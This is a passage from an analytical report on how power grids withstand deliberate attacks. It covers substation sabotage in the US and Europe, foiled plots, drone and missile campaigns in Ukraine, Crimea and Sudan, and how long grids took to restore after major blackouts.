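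If the results showed that ordinary combinations of four or five losses often brought down an interconnection with all its defences working, the nine-substation claim would be stronger than its critics acknowledge. If they showed collapse only at peak demand and with load shedding switched off, the objections that Energy Department officials raised in 2014 would be justified.

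## What physical attacks in peacetime have done

Most large blackouts begin by accident, but saboteurs choose where and when to do damage, so past attacks are a more direct test of how grids cope with deliberate harm. Since 2013, attacks on substations and power lines in the United States and Europe have blacked out towns, a county and parts of cities, for about four days in the worst cases. None has set off cascading failures across a wider grid.

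### From Metcalf to Moore County

On 16 April 2013, an attack damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. Operators rerouted power and avoided a local blackout, but the utility needed 27 days to return the site to service. Five years later, the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* still described the attacker as unknown. The attack led directly to the CIP-014 standard.

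In September 2016 someone attacked a much smaller substation in Utah. About 13,000 rural customers reportedly lost power for up to eight hours, according to the Congressional Research Service. The attack cut off far more people than the one at Metcalf, though it destroyed far less equipment. A man later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to eight years in prison.

The most serious US case was in Moore County, North Carolina, on 3 December 2022, when attacks on two substations cut power to about 45,000 customers. The last customers got power back four days later. The rest of the region kept power throughout. The state's medical examiner ruled the death of an 87-year-old woman during the outage a homicide. Two years after the attack, investigators had not announced an arrest.

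A separate series of seven attacks in Oregon and Washington between August and December 2022 caused at least five outages, interrupted power for about 8,592 people and did about $911,000 of damage, according to OPB's *Washington man pleads guilty to string of power station attacks* (2026). Zachary Rosenthal, a Washington man, pleaded guilty to federal charges over the attacks on 3 December 2026. A co-defendant had pleaded guilty in October 2025 to damaging one substation. KIRO 7's *Former Tacoma resident pleads guilty in string of power substation attacks* (2026) counts eight substations, perhaps because it includes the one the co-defendant damaged, and gives Rosenthal's sentencing date as 1 April 2027.

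Rosenthal admitted cutting off power to thousands of customers in order to steal, and prosecutors told KIRO 7 that this was their office's second case of people attacking substations to burgle businesses. Two other men attacked four substations near Tacoma on Christmas Day 2022, cutting off more than 14,000 customers, and later pleaded guilty. At the time, federal officials feared a link to neo-Nazi groups, and an FBI memo warned of attacks meant to bring about "societal collapse". Neither plea agreement in the Rosenthal case links the defendants to extremists, OPB reported.

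Other attacks from that period remain unexplained. In June 2022 an intruder at a substation in Morton, Washington, cut power to 7,500 customers. Federal officials declined to tell OPB whether they were still investigating.

The Rosenthal case is also relevant to the exhaustion view, which holds that repeated damage can outpace repair. A small group made seven attacks in four months, close to the rate of two transformer losses a month that would leave the imaginary 40-transformer region short of power. But the attacks didn't wear the grid down, because each one did little harm. The damage averaged about $130,000 per attack, far less than the price of a large power transformer, and customers got their power back each time.

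### Arson in Berlin

Berlin has had two large outages caused by arson, four months apart. The first began at about 3.30 a.m. on 9 September 2025, with a fire on two electricity pylons in the south-east of the city. Stromnetz Berlin, the city's grid operator, reported in *Power failure in Berlin-Johannisthal* (2025) that around 50,000 households and commercial customers had lost power. It restored the last of them shortly after 4.30 p.m. on 11 September, about 60 hours later, according to its *5. Update / End of power outage in Berlin-Johannisthal* (2025). A state secretary gave the same figures to the city parliament's security committee, according to its minutes, Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Inhaltsprotokoll InnSichO 19/57* (2025).

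Engineers ended the outage with a temporary fix, connecting two lines near the damaged pylons. They had not yet begun to repair the damaged lines.

The second attack was a fire at a cable bridge in the south-west on 3 January 2026. The fire brigade received the first report at 6.12 a.m., and the grid operator reported a fault 14 minutes later. The attack affected about 106,000 people, according to the city government's answer to a member of parliament (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Linksterroristischer Anschlag auf die Berliner Stromversorgung*, 2026). The member's question cited public figures of 45,000 households and more than 2,200 businesses.

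Stromnetz Berlin's *Electricity is now restored for everyone* (2026) reports that the outage lasted around 100 hours, the longest in the city's post-war history. Some press reports put it at nearly a week. Many customers got their power back much sooner. On Tuesday, the fourth day, about 24,700 households and 1,120 businesses were still without power, according to DW (2026). These figures imply between 1.7 million and 4.7 million customer-hours without power. The upper figure assumes that everyone waited the full 100 hours, and the lower one counts only those still waiting when Tuesday began.

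Customer-hours do not capture all the effects of an outage that long in midwinter. The city government's answer lists four hospitals, two clinics and 74 care facilities in the affected area. Power returned to the hospitals very quickly, so the fire brigade turned to the care homes, checking heating, building temperatures and residents who needed ventilators. Crews made 136 patient transfers to hospitals or care facilities. Mobile phone networks failed at times, and a police station lost heating and lighting for several hours because its emergency generator was defective. The city opened five emergency shelters. The district had no official emergency help points ready, so its staff improvised one in the town hall.

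The police investigations have moved slowly. A far-left group calling itself Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group) claimed the January attack online, and federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation within days. The government then offered a €1 million reward, The Local (2026) reported. By July, federal police had reportedly identified suspects but not named them (Mandurino, *Ermittlungs-Durchbruch nach Berliner Blackout*, 2026, citing the newspaper Welt am Sonntag).

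Investigators in the September 2025 case suspect four people aged 28 to 36 from the far-left scene. Police searched 17 homes and other premises in March 2026, and the suspects went to court over the devices police seized. dpa-AFX's *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026) reported that the investigation was still open a year after the attack.

### More attacks in France and Germany

The largest outage on this list happened in south-eastern France on 24 May 2025, when attacks on a substation and a power line within hours of each other cut off about 160,000 homes in and around Cannes for about five hours. Both attacks hit supplies to the same area, and the outage did not spread beyond it.

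Germany has had further attacks since the second Berlin fire. An arson attack on a substation in June 2026 blacked out much of Reutlingen, in the south-west, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Anschläge auf die Stromversorgung in Deutschland* (2026).

The case that most resembles a coordinated attack on the high-voltage grid came nearly three months later. An attacker sabotaged a substation in Brandenburg, in the north-east, and hours later a short circuit knocked out lines at another substation near Cologne, in the west. Security officials in both states said they could not rule out a foreign power, according to Associated Press' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026). On 8 September police arrested a 48-year-old man who had explosives with him. He had claimed responsibility for the attacks, and federal prosecutors took over the case two days after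 his arrest, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundesanwaltschaft übernimmt Ermittlungen zu Strom-Sabotage* (2026).

If one man did carry out both attacks, an individual can hit major sites far apart on the same day without help from a state. The N-1 criterion partly explains why Germany's grid kept running, since the hours between the two attacks gave operators more than enough time to adjust after the first.

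A smaller attack in Berlin followed on 5 October. It left 19 businesses without mains power until emergency generators took over at about 9 a.m. (Steinmüller, 2026, *„Kinder des Zorns“ bekennt sich zu Brandstiftung in Marzahn*). A previously unknown group claimed responsibility for it and named three companies whose products have both civilian and military uses.

The table lists the main completed attacks. None of them caused a cascade.

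| Attack | Customers affected and duration | Legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, California, April 2013 | Local blackout avoided by rerouting | Attacker still unknown in 2018 |
| Utah, September 2016 | 13,000 for up to eight hours | Guilty plea and eight-year sentence |
| Morton, Washington, June 2022 | 7,500 | No known link to the Rosenthal case |
| Oregon and Washington, August to December 2022 | About 8,592 people, in at least five outages | Two guilty pleas, with Rosenthal's sentencing due in April 2027 |
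| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | About 45,000 for up to four days | No arrest announced in the first two years |
| Near Tacoma, Washington, December 2022 | More than 14,000 | Two guilty pleas |
| Cannes, France, May 2025 | About 160,000 homes for about five hours | Criminal investigation |
| Berlin, September 2025 | About 50,000 for up to 60 hours | Four suspects under investigation a year later |
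| Berlin, January 2026 | 45,000 households and over 2,200 businesses for up to 100 hours | Suspects reportedly identified by July 2026 |
| Brandenburg and near Cologne, about September 2026 | Power lines out of service | One man arrested, with federal prosecutors in charge |
| Berlin, October 2026 | 19 businesses, on generators the same morning | Claimed by a previously unknown group |

### Plots that police stopped

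Some people have planned much larger attacks than anyone has carried out. In February 2022 three men pleaded guilty in Ohio to a federal charge over a plan to attack substations in different parts of the United States. According to prosecutors, they had discussed whether months without power might start a race war. The plan resembled the nine-substation scenario, but they did not carry it out.

Prosecutors in Maryland charged Sarah Beth Clendaniel and Brandon Russell, the founder of a neo-Nazi group, in February 2023 with conspiring to attack several substations around Baltimore. Clendaniel pleaded guilty and received 18 years in prison in September 2024. A jury convicted Russell in February 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years that August. Clendaniel had told an FBI informant that the attack would "completely destroy this whole city". The convictions establish that the two agreed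 on a plan, but the court did not have to decide whether the attack would have done that much damage.

Two US cases involved drones. In 2020 a modified drone crashed near a substation in Pennsylvania without causing damage. The following year, the federal government warned state and local officials that someone appeared to have altered it to "specifically target energy infrastructure" (Utility Dive). The warning did not identify who had flown it. In November 2024 the FBI arrested a Tennessee man and accused him of trying to damage a substation with a drone (RTO Insider, 2026). He had confided in undercover FBI employees, so the plan was never likely to cut anyone's power.

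The number of failed plots is a poor guide to how many capable groups exist, because police can only report the plots they find. Plotters who confided in strangers or informants were the easiest to catch, and a more careful group might have gone unnoticed until it acted. Informants may also have encouraged some suspects to go further than they would have alone. The cases do show that some people already want to cause the kind of blackout Jon Wellinghoff, the former FERC chairman, warned about, and that those who came closest to trying it lacked the skill their plans required.

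### What the incident totals count

News reports often cite a much larger number of attacks than this. Companies reported almost 1,700 physical security incidents to NERC's information-sharing centre in 2022 and about 2,800 in 2023. NERC said that about 3 per cent of the 2023 incidents, or roughly 84, led to outages or other operational problems.

The totals include much more than attempts to cut off power. NERC's physical security reports cover stray drones, copper thefts and gunshots at transmission lines, RTO Insider noted. Copper thieves want the metal, and someone who shoots at a line may just be using it for target practice. Many of the drone reports may not involve an attack either. Melissa Swisher, an executive at the drone-monitoring company SkySafe, told Utility Dive that most drone incidents near critical infrastructure appeared to involve surveillance or reconnaissance. Her company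 sells detection services, so she had no commercial reason to play down the threat.

The total can also rise because companies report more of the incidents that occur. NERC's rules have required companies to report physical security events to the centre since 2013, the Congressional Research Service wrote, but in practice companies decide which minor events to report. After Moore County, a guard who might once have ignored a hole in a fence had good reason to report it. If companies had reported 60 per cent of minor incidents in 2022 and 95 per cent in 2023, the total would have risen by more than half with no change in the number of incidents. It isn't possible to tell from the centre's figures how much of a rise comes from fuller reporting and how much from more incidents.

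The Secure the Grid Coalition's average of about 79 a year is much lower mainly because it excludes incidents that companies did not attribute to physical attack. Comparing the two series would give the false impression of a large surge.

The two totals are useful for measuring how often people get close to grid equipment and how rarely they disrupt the supply when they do. They do not measure the risk of a national blackout, because a thousand copper thefts at separate substations are not equivalent to one coordinated attack.

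### How much the record proves

The completed attacks are good evidence that a grid can survive the loss of a large substation. Metcalf, a large site, lost 17 transformers, but operators kept the power on.

Even so, there have been few serious attacks. If each of ten attacks had a one in ten chance of starting a cascade, there would still be about a one in three chance that none of them did. At a much higher risk, such as one in four per attack, the chance of no cascades would fall to about one in 18. The record can rule out the most alarming estimates for a single attack, but not a modest risk that would still matter to a regulator.

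The record of peacetime attacks, like NERC's single-site simulations, is far weaker evidence about losing several sites at once than about losing one. Even a hundred more attacks like Moore County's would not help settle the nine-substation dispute. An attack on five sites at once would test ten pairs of losses and every larger combination, but five attacks a month apart would test none. The closest cases, in Cannes and in Germany in September 2026, each involved two sites attacked hours apart.

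The completed attacks also come mostly from people who weren't trying to bring down an interconnection, so it isn't surprising that none of them did. Burglars wanted to cut power to a few streets. Some of those who claimed attacks in Berlin said they were targeting particular companies or the fossil fuel economy. A group that wanted to cause a collapse would plan differently, although the Ohio and Baltimore cases suggest that it might still be unable to cause one.

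Repairs after a single attack may also be misleadingly quick. Stromnetz Berlin thanked the army, the federal disaster relief agency and many other grid operators for their help in January 2026. If one team needs 100 hours to repair each damaged site, ten teams could repair ten sites hit at once in 100 hours, but a single team would need about six weeks. No peacetime attack has yet tested how many sites a country could repair at the same time.

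## What drone campaigns in war have done

Armies have repeatedly hit many important parts of a grid at once, which no peacetime attacker has done. Since October 2022 Russia has launched thousands of missiles and tens of thousands of drones at Ukraine, many of them at its power system. Ukraine has had months of severe power shortages, and operators have had to put its grid back together more than once. In 2026 drones also blacked out Russian-occupied Crimea and much of Sudan's capital.

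### Ukraine from 2022 to 2025

Russia began attacking power stations across Ukraine in October 2022. Ukraine came closest to a nationwide blackout on 23 November that year, when missile strikes disconnected its nuclear power stations and left most customers without electricity. Engineers reconnected the stations within about two days. According to Global Rift, Russia has launched a new campaign every autumn since then.

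Eurelectric (2026), the association of Europe's electricity industry, launched a report on lessons from the war in Ukraine at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. According to Power Magazine's *Europe's Grid Is Already a Hybrid War Target*, the report describes how Russia first concentrated on the transmission network, then turned to power stations once Ukraine had shown that it could reconnect a fragmented grid. Russia apparently found that breaking up the network did not keep the country dark for long.

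Lost power stations were harder to make up for. Dispatchable capacity is the capacity of power stations that operators can turn up or down on demand. According to the IEA, Ukraine's fell from about 38 gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW each) to 19 GW in the year after the invasion of February 2022, and to 12 GW after heavy attacks in spring 2024. Part of the loss came from Russia occupying some power stations.

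Ukraine had rolling blackouts over the summer of 2024, according to the IEA's *10 key energy actions that can help safeguard Ukraine’s fragile energy security*. In late August, Russia attacked with more than 200 missiles and drones at once. The IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security and the Coming Winter* (2024) found that air defences had been unable to prevent major damage.

Repairs then made progress for a while, and Ukraine added small generators and batteries, according to the IEA. *Ukraine’s Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead* (2026) reports that an estimated 17.6 GW was back in service before the next winter, and cites the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, as saying that less than 10 GW remained after that winter's strikes.

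| Time | Generating capacity available |
|---|---|
| Before the invasion of February 2022 | About 38 GW |
| A year later | About 19 GW |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | About 12 GW |
| Before the winter of 2025–26 | 17.6 GW |
| Mid-January 2026 | About 11 GW |
| After the winter of 2025–26 | Under 10 GW |

These figures come from several sources that may define capacity differently, but they suggest that Ukraine lost more capacity in one winter than it had restored in more than a year.

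Counts of the attacks vary much more than the capacity figures. Eurelectric's report cites the conflict monitor ACLED's count of 1,065 attacks on energy infrastructure up to the end of 2024, and another 1,225 in 2025, or about three a day. Ukraine's energy ministry counted 4,500 attacks in 2025, about twelve a day, according to the IEA. The two totals for 2025 may differ because one treats a night of strikes as a single attack and the other counts every site. Eurelectric also warned that public records are incomplete for security reasons.

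### The winter of 2025–26

The IEA reports that Ukrainian households went through 1,951 hours of power cuts in 2025, more than a fifth of the year. If that is what an average household lost, it equals 81 full days, or more than 120 blackouts as long as Spain's 16-hour one. If it instead counts the hours in which cuts were in force somewhere, the average household lost less. The cuts were spread out day by day, which is much easier to live with than 81 days in a row because people can charge batteries and heat water in between.

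The worst shortage came in January 2026, during one of the harshest winters in years. Demand reached 18 GW, but the system could supply about 11 GW. Some areas, including Kyiv, lost power for 17 hours or more a day.

The national shortage cannot explain cuts that long. If operators had shared a 7 GW shortfall equally among all customers, each would have lost power for 7/18 of the day, or about nine hours and twenty minutes. Operators normally spare hospitals and other essential services, which lengthens the cuts for everyone else. Damage to the network around a city can lengthen them further.

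Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026) reports that on 31 January attacks temporarily disconnected the power systems of Ukraine and Moldova from continental Europe. This was at least one exception to the Razumkov Centre's finding that Ukraine's grid stayed synchronised with its neighbours that winter.

Electricity imports helped, and they depended on market rules as well as physical links. On 17 January, Ukraine raised the price cap on its day-ahead power market, which made it worthwhile for traders to bring in expensive foreign electricity. Imports rose from an average of 775 MW to more than 1,700 MW, according to the long version of the review by Stubbe and colleagues, published by Green Deal Ukraina. Even the higher figure was less than a tenth of peak demand.

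Preparation affected how well cities coped. According to the IEA, Kharkiv, close to the front line, kept its heating going with heat pumps, small combined heat-and-power units and mobile boiler houses after its central systems failed. Kyiv was less prepared, and more than 5,500 residential buildings there had no heat.

By spring the shortage had shrunk to about 1 GW in periods without air strikes, because people used less power and solar panels produced more.

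### The autumn of 2026

In August 2026 Shmyhal said that Russia had destroyed or damaged more than 80 per cent of Ukraine's generating capacity since 2022, according to IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity*.

Using public reports, journalists at the Ukrainian site Texty.org.ua counted 76 strikes on the country's power system in August, 93 in September and a record 227 in October (Holovinskyi, Harasym and Lytvynov, *Як Росія намагається зруйнувати енергосистему України*, 2026).

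The October attacks quickly used up any margin the grid had. At the end of September the grid operator, Ukrenergo, could still cancel the power cuts it had scheduled for the next day. On the night of 13 October an attack significantly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power, President Volodymyr Zelensky said. Four days later Ukrenergo announced scheduled cuts in every region.

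Zelensky counted 76 strikes on electricity, oil and gas facilities in the week after Donald Trump announced an "energy ceasefire", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*. Attacks on one night then cut off at least 550,000 families.

*Росія за три дні зими завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці України* (2026), from the news digest h.ua, reports that Ukrainian crews restored power to almost 15 million customers in November and that Russia struck energy sites more than 40 times in the first three days of December. The 15 million probably includes many households several times, since a customer may be counted after each outage, and much of the crews' work consists of repairing the same damage again.

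Repair work has become deadly. Strikes in Kyiv killed three energy workers on 2 December, and ten more were in hospital after attacks there and in two other regions, according to h.ua's *Російські атаки пошкодили енергетику в шести областях* (2026). *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Shmyhal accused Russia of targeting repair crews. A United Nations commission of inquiry has accused Russia of crimes against humanity over its strikes on energy sites.

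On 5 December attacks left some customers in six regions without power. Ukrenergo announced round-the-clock scheduled cuts for the next day in most regions, with one to three groups of customers off at a time, according to h.ua's *6 грудня в більшості областей запровадять цілодобові відключення електроенергії* (2026). Ukrinform's *На Дніпропетровщині після масштабного знеструмлення повертають графіки відключень світла* (2026) reported that Dnipropetrovsk region recovered from a large-scale outage that day by returning to its ordinary schedule of cuts rather than to uninterrupted power.

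### Occupied Crimea

Ukraine has run its own campaign against the grid in territory that Russia occupies. *Ukrainian Drone Swarms Kill Crimea Power Grid, Fires Visible From Space* (Korshak, 2026) reports that an attack of 450 to more than 600 drones on the night of 5 July 2026 caused a total blackout across Crimea. Parts of three other occupied regions also lost power. Russia said it had shot down 519 drones.

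The blackout in Crimea came after about a week of strikes on the peninsula's grid. Chapple reported in *Crimea Goes Dark As Ukrainian Drones Target Electrical Grid* that the local supplier listed 19 cities and settlements that still had no power on 7 July. If the list was complete, engineers had reconnected most of the peninsula within about two days. But the list would not have included places that had power back for only a few hours a day.

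More outages followed in August. On 12 October parts of Crimea went without light and water because the occupation authorities had limited consumption to avoid overloading the network. Early on 24 October, drones attacked energy infrastructure outside Sevastopol. The city temporarily lost power, and there were outages in Simferopol, Yalta and four other towns, according to h.ua's *Атака безпілотників спричинила масштабний блекаут в окупованому Криму* (2026). Essential public buildings switched to backup power.

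The same digest repeats a Ukrainian claim that the country's drone forces had hit 456 energy sites in three months, or about five a day. The figure covers Russia and all the occupied territories, not just Crimea, and counts sites hit regardless of whether or for how long they lost power. Ukraine's forces had earlier claimed 44 sites in ten days, a similar rate, but this is not independent confirmation because both figures come from the same source.

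Crimea is the clearest recorded case of drone attacks blacking out a whole grid. Its grid is small and on a peninsula, with far fewer neighbouring grids to draw power from than a region inside a large interconnection has. Its collapse is therefore more relevant to weakly connected grids, such as Iberia's in 2025, than to the eastern United States.

### One substation in Sudan

Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have been at war since April 2023. Before dawn on 27 October 2026, a drone strike on a major substation on the outskirts of Khartoum left large parts of the capital without electricity for more than 12 hours, according to ABC News' *Large parts of Sudan's capital lose power after drone attack* (2026), an Associated Press report. Hospitals and bakeries relied on generators. One man in the south of the city, who needed a refrigerator for his insulin, said he had gone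 17 hours without power or water.

An anonymous electricity company official estimated that the strike could affect 60 per cent of the capital's supply. He said it was the second strike on the same substation that year and blamed the Rapid Support Forces. The company acknowledged serious damage to several main stations and power lines but did not explain the cause. It warned that rationing would be longer than usual until it finished repairs, and gave no date for completing them.

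The company's statement leaves some doubt about whether one damaged substation caused the whole outage. If it did, a single strike did far more harm than the Metcalf attack, which caused no blackout. But Khartoum's network had been through more than three years of war and may have had few spare routes for power left.

There is less evidence from the Gulf. Power Magazine wrote that conflicts in the Middle East had shown again how quickly modern warfare destroys electricity infrastructure, but it gave no count of strikes or affected customers. The Iranian drone attacks that the Atlantic Council described in several Gulf states hit oil and gas facilities. Neither account of the war that began on 28 February 2026 includes a measured blackout to compare with those in Ukraine, Crimea and Sudan.

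### Separating drones from missiles

Drones have replaced missiles as the most numerous weapon in Russia's campaign. Eurelectric's report cites an estimate that more than 6,500 missiles and 3,500 drones had destroyed about half of Ukraine's energy infrastructure by September 2023. That is nearly two missiles for every drone. For 2025, the energy ministry reports 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones, or about 28 drones for every missile. Both sets of figures may include weapons aimed at other targets, but that would not explain such a large change.

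IntelliNews argued that a ballistic missile can flatten a power station with one direct hit, while drones can force a refinery to stop for repairs but cannot destroy it outright. If so, missiles may account for much of the generating capacity Ukraine has lost, even in years when they were a small share of launches. Attacks often combined both weapons. On 8 November 2025, Russia used 450 drones and 45 missiles to hit 25 places, cutting power across five regions, and public accounts do not identify which weapon caused which outage.

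The attacks in Crimea and Khartoum are more useful here because reports of both mention only drones. They suggest that drones can black out a city or a small grid for hours or days without missiles. Neither shows that drones can destroy most of a country's power stations.

Holovinskyi and colleagues explain that smaller substations and individual power lines used to make little sense as targets, because a missile could cost more than the thing it hit. Cheap drones let Russia attack many more sites, each of which supplies fewer people. These attacks cause more local outages and more work for repair crews, even if no single site is critical.

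A drone campaign can be expensive even when each drone is cheap. IntelliNews reported that some estimates put the cost of Ukraine's drone attacks on Russia at $1 billion a month. A small group could perhaps afford one night of attacks like those on Crimea in July, but not a sustained campaign.

Cyberattacks have done much less damage than either weapon. In 2015 hackers cut off power to hundreds of thousands of Ukrainian customers, in the first confirmed cyberattack to disrupt a power grid. In April 2022 Ukraine stopped an attack that would have cut off power to an estimated 2 million people. The IEA found that no publicly reported cyberattack on energy infrastructure since the invasion had been decisive. The Ukrainian energy company DTEK told Eurelectric that such attacks had increased by 30 to 40 per cent since the invasion and were accelerating as both sides used AI.

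### How the numbers compare with nine substations

The attack on 8 November 2025 hit 25 places and the one on 13 October 2026 damaged 26 sites, each nearly three times the nine in the popular claim. The second left at least 600,000 people without power, in a country of tens of millions. The contrast with the claim is even greater over a longer period, since about half of Ukraine's large network substations had been destroyed or damaged by 2024, according to 112.ua's summary of an IEA assessment.

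Ukraine's experience rules out the idea that a modern grid must collapse for months once it has lost a handful of major sites. It is weaker evidence about a simultaneous attack, because Ukraine lost its substations over two years and crews were repairing them throughout. If a grid has 100 large substations, attacks damage 50 of them over 24 months, and each takes three months to repair, only about six are out of service at a time on average. A grid that lost all 50 in one night would have half its large substations out of service at once.

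The nights with 25 or 26 damaged sites come closer to the scenario FERC's staff modelled, which was the total loss of nine substations at peak demand. But "significantly damaged" covers a wide range, and the energy sites may include power stations and gas facilities as well as substations. No one has published an analysis of whether the damaged sites form the kind of combination that collapsed the grid in FERC's model.

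Most of Ukraine lost power within hours of coordinated strikes in November 2022, as did all of Crimea in July 2026. Both events support part of the claim, because they show that an attack can bring down a whole grid. In both cases an army used large numbers of weapons, and engineers reconnected most customers in days. Nothing in these wars matches the 18 months in the claim. The long shortages in Ukraine came from more than four years of repeated attacks, as the exhaustion view predicts.

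### What carries over to a country at peace

A peacetime grid lacks several protections that have limited the damage in Ukraine, so the war may make grids look sturdier than they are. The most important is air defence, which the IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) calls the best way to protect energy infrastructure. DTEK told Eurelectric that even when 60 to 70 per cent of weapons were shot down, the rest were devastating. Popova's *The winter war* (2026) gives interception rates from about 40 to 99 per cent, depending on the type of drone. If defenders stop two-thirds of 300 drones, 100 get through. An attacker would need to launch only 100 to get the same number through to a grid with no air defence, so the number launched at Ukraine overstates how many an attack on such a grid would take.

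Ukraine also has crews who repair strike damage every day. The IEA found that keeping engineers on staff, rather than outsourcing maintenance as many companies had, was essential to making repairs that quickly. Concrete and other barriers around equipment roughly halve the damage from indirect hits. Most utilities in countries at peace have never needed such crews or barriers to this degree.

Donated foreign equipment has helped Ukraine repair its grid, but much of it did not fit without extra engineering. Two large transformers from Lithuania were an exception. Crews could install them immediately because both countries had inherited the same voltage levels from the Soviet grid. Ukraine's energy ministry also set up a "Mobile Brigade" to recover usable equipment from closed power stations across Europe. A single country attacked in peacetime could expect similar help and might get it faster.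 If several countries were attacked at the same time, they would compete for the same parts.

Ukraine's least obvious advantage was the spare capacity it started with. The IEA describes the Soviet-era system as having ample reserve generation and a robust, highly integrated network. The war then cut demand by destroying or closing many factories. The 19 GW of capacity that remained after the first year was slightly more than the 18 GW that Ukraine needed at the peak of January 2026. A grid with only a fifth more capacity than its peak demand would fall short after losing more than a sixth of that capacity.

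Small, scattered generators have survived much better than big ones. By early 2026, attacks had damaged or destroyed more than half of Ukraine's centralised capacity but just 7 per cent of its distributed capacity, such as rooftop solar panels and small gas engines. The IEA takes this as a reason for other countries to decentralise. Part of the difference may reflect Russia's choice of targets, since an attacker with limited missiles would aim for large power stations first. If a country replaced all its large stations with small ones, attackers might adapt.

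Some features of the war in Ukraine make grids look weaker than they would be in peacetime. Repeated strikes and air alerts slow repairs, and Russia occupies some of Ukraine's power stations, which no saboteur could do. After a single attack on a country at peace, even a severe one, crews could repair the grid without new strikes destroying their work.

A first large drone attack on an unprepared country could cut off power to more people than a similar attack on Ukraine does now, because the country would have no defenses to shoot down the drones and its grid operators would have no practice responding. The outage would probably be shorter than Ukraine's shortages, though, unless the attacker could strike repeatedly.

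Preparedness in the rest of Europe is hard to judge. Eurelectric asked utilities to rate their own readiness for hybrid threats and crises from 1 to 10, and the average was 6.7. Eurelectric considers this too high because the utilities that took part already cared about the subject. It found the Nordic and Baltic countries furthest ahead. In Finland, the grid operator joins national defence exercises and receives classified briefings, and the authorities oversee compulsory stockpiles. Elsewhere, contact between utilities and governments was mostly informal, and information tended to flow in only one direction.

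## How long recovery takes

Engineers reconnected most of Ukraine within days of its worst grid collapse, but the country is still short of power. The claim that a few attacks could leave the United States without power for weeks, months or 18 months is based on the mistaken assumption that restarting a grid takes as long as replacing wrecked equipment.

### How operators restart an intact grid

IESO's *Looking Back at Blackout 2003* describes the stages of Ontario's restart. Operators first work out how much of the grid has lost power and which customers need it soonest. They bring generators back, then energise the remaining high-voltage lines and supply critical customers. Local companies reconnect everyone else in their own areas.

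The first hours are slow because a small island can take on only a little demand at a time. If operators connect a 25 MW district when 500 MW of generators are running, the frequency would fall at almost 0.4 hertz per second until the generators respond, according to the formula used earlier for an island short of power. With 50,000 MW running, it would fall a hundred times more slowly. If operators added 5 per cent to the running capacity every ten minutes, they would need about nine and a half hours to grow an island from 500 MW to 8,000 MW, but only a little over an hour if they started from 5,700 MW.

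In the 2003 blackout, part of western New York stayed on as an island supplying about 5,700 MW of demand. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that this island formed the basis for restoration in both New York and Ontario. The restart still took far longer than a simple calculation would give, because not all power stations are ready when operators need them.

### Measured times in 2003 and 2025

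*Utilities Fight to Return Power to the People After Largest Blackout Ever*, an article in the trade magazine ENR, reports that about 90 per cent of the lost power was back by midday on 15 August 2003, some 20 hours after the collapse. Restoration times varied widely from place to place. Most of the 2003 figures below come from clock times that companies gave the US government, collected in *Major Disturbances and Unusual Occurrences, 2003* (2019), a table from the EIA, the Energy Department's statistics agency. The Task Force supplies the figures for 1965 and 1977.

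| Blackout | Place | Time until power was back |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | North-eastern United States and Ontario | Up to 13 hours |
| 1977 | New York City | Up to 26 hours |
| 2003 | Upstate New York, from Buffalo to Albany | About 8 hours |
| 2003 | New York City and Westchester County | About 29 hours |
| 2003 | Ontario's grid | Within 30 hours |
| 2003 | South-east Michigan, including Detroit | About 39 hours |
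| 2003 | North-east Ohio | About 52 hours |
| 2003 | Last parts of the United States | Four days |
| 2025 | Portugal | About 12 hours |
| 2025 | Spain, all high-voltage substations | About 15 and a half hours |
| 2025 | Spain, 99.95 per cent of demand | About 18 and a half hours |

The recorded end of a blackout depends on how the end is defined. NYISO, New York's grid operator, reported that it had fully restored power to the state in less than 30 hours, but the government table lists the end as just after midnight on 18 August, more than three days after the collapse. The later time may mark the end of emergency operations.

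Ontario's grid was restored within 30 hours, but the province stayed in a state of emergency until 22 August because its power stations had not returned to full output. Homes and businesses cut peak demand by 15 to 20 per cent each day at the operator's request. Even so, parts of the province had rolling blackouts for more than a week, according to the Task Force. Power can therefore remain short after a restart, even when nothing has been destroyed.

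In the 2025 blackout, Spain re-energised its first substation at 12:43 p.m., ten minutes after the collapse, through its link with France (Red Eléctrica, 2025). By about 5 p.m. the company had restored power in parts of ten regions. Operators in Spain and Portugal drew on hydroelectric plants and on help from France and Morocco, according to FAU (2025), a German university's early report on the blackout. Portugal resynchronised with the continental grid at 6:36 p.m. and finished restoring its own grid at 12:22 a.m.

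Spain needed that outside help. Power Magazine reports that operators tried and failed to build islands from black-start generators in at least six areas, and then had to energise those areas from neighbouring ones. Some black-start units were hard to start, and solar and wind plants that operators could not control destabilised the small islands. Phone systems failed at power stations and local distribution companies. A blackout would become harder to end once the batteries in the telephone network ran out. The European experts recommended realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of backup communications.

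If the nine-substation claim is right, most of this help would be unavailable because all three US interconnections would be down together. Some neighbours might still have power. Quebec kept almost all its power in 2003 because it connects to the rest of the East mainly through direct-current links, and it supplied part of Ontario throughout. The measured times come from grids serving tens of millions of people, but they may be too short for this case because no operator has ever had to restart an entire interconnection on the scale of the eastern United States.

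### When transformers are gone

When an attack has destroyed transformers, operators still restart the rest of the grid first. Their quickest remedy is to reroute power, as they did during the Metcalf attack and after the first Berlin fire.

If the remaining routes cannot carry enough power to meet demand, customers get partial service. A region might need 1,000 MW on its hottest days but be able to import only 850 MW after an attack. In the 18 months before replacements arrive, demand might exceed 850 MW for four hours a day on 60 days, averaging 925 MW during those hours, 75 MW more than the region could import. If operators shared the cuts equally, each customer would lose about 20 hours of supply over that period.

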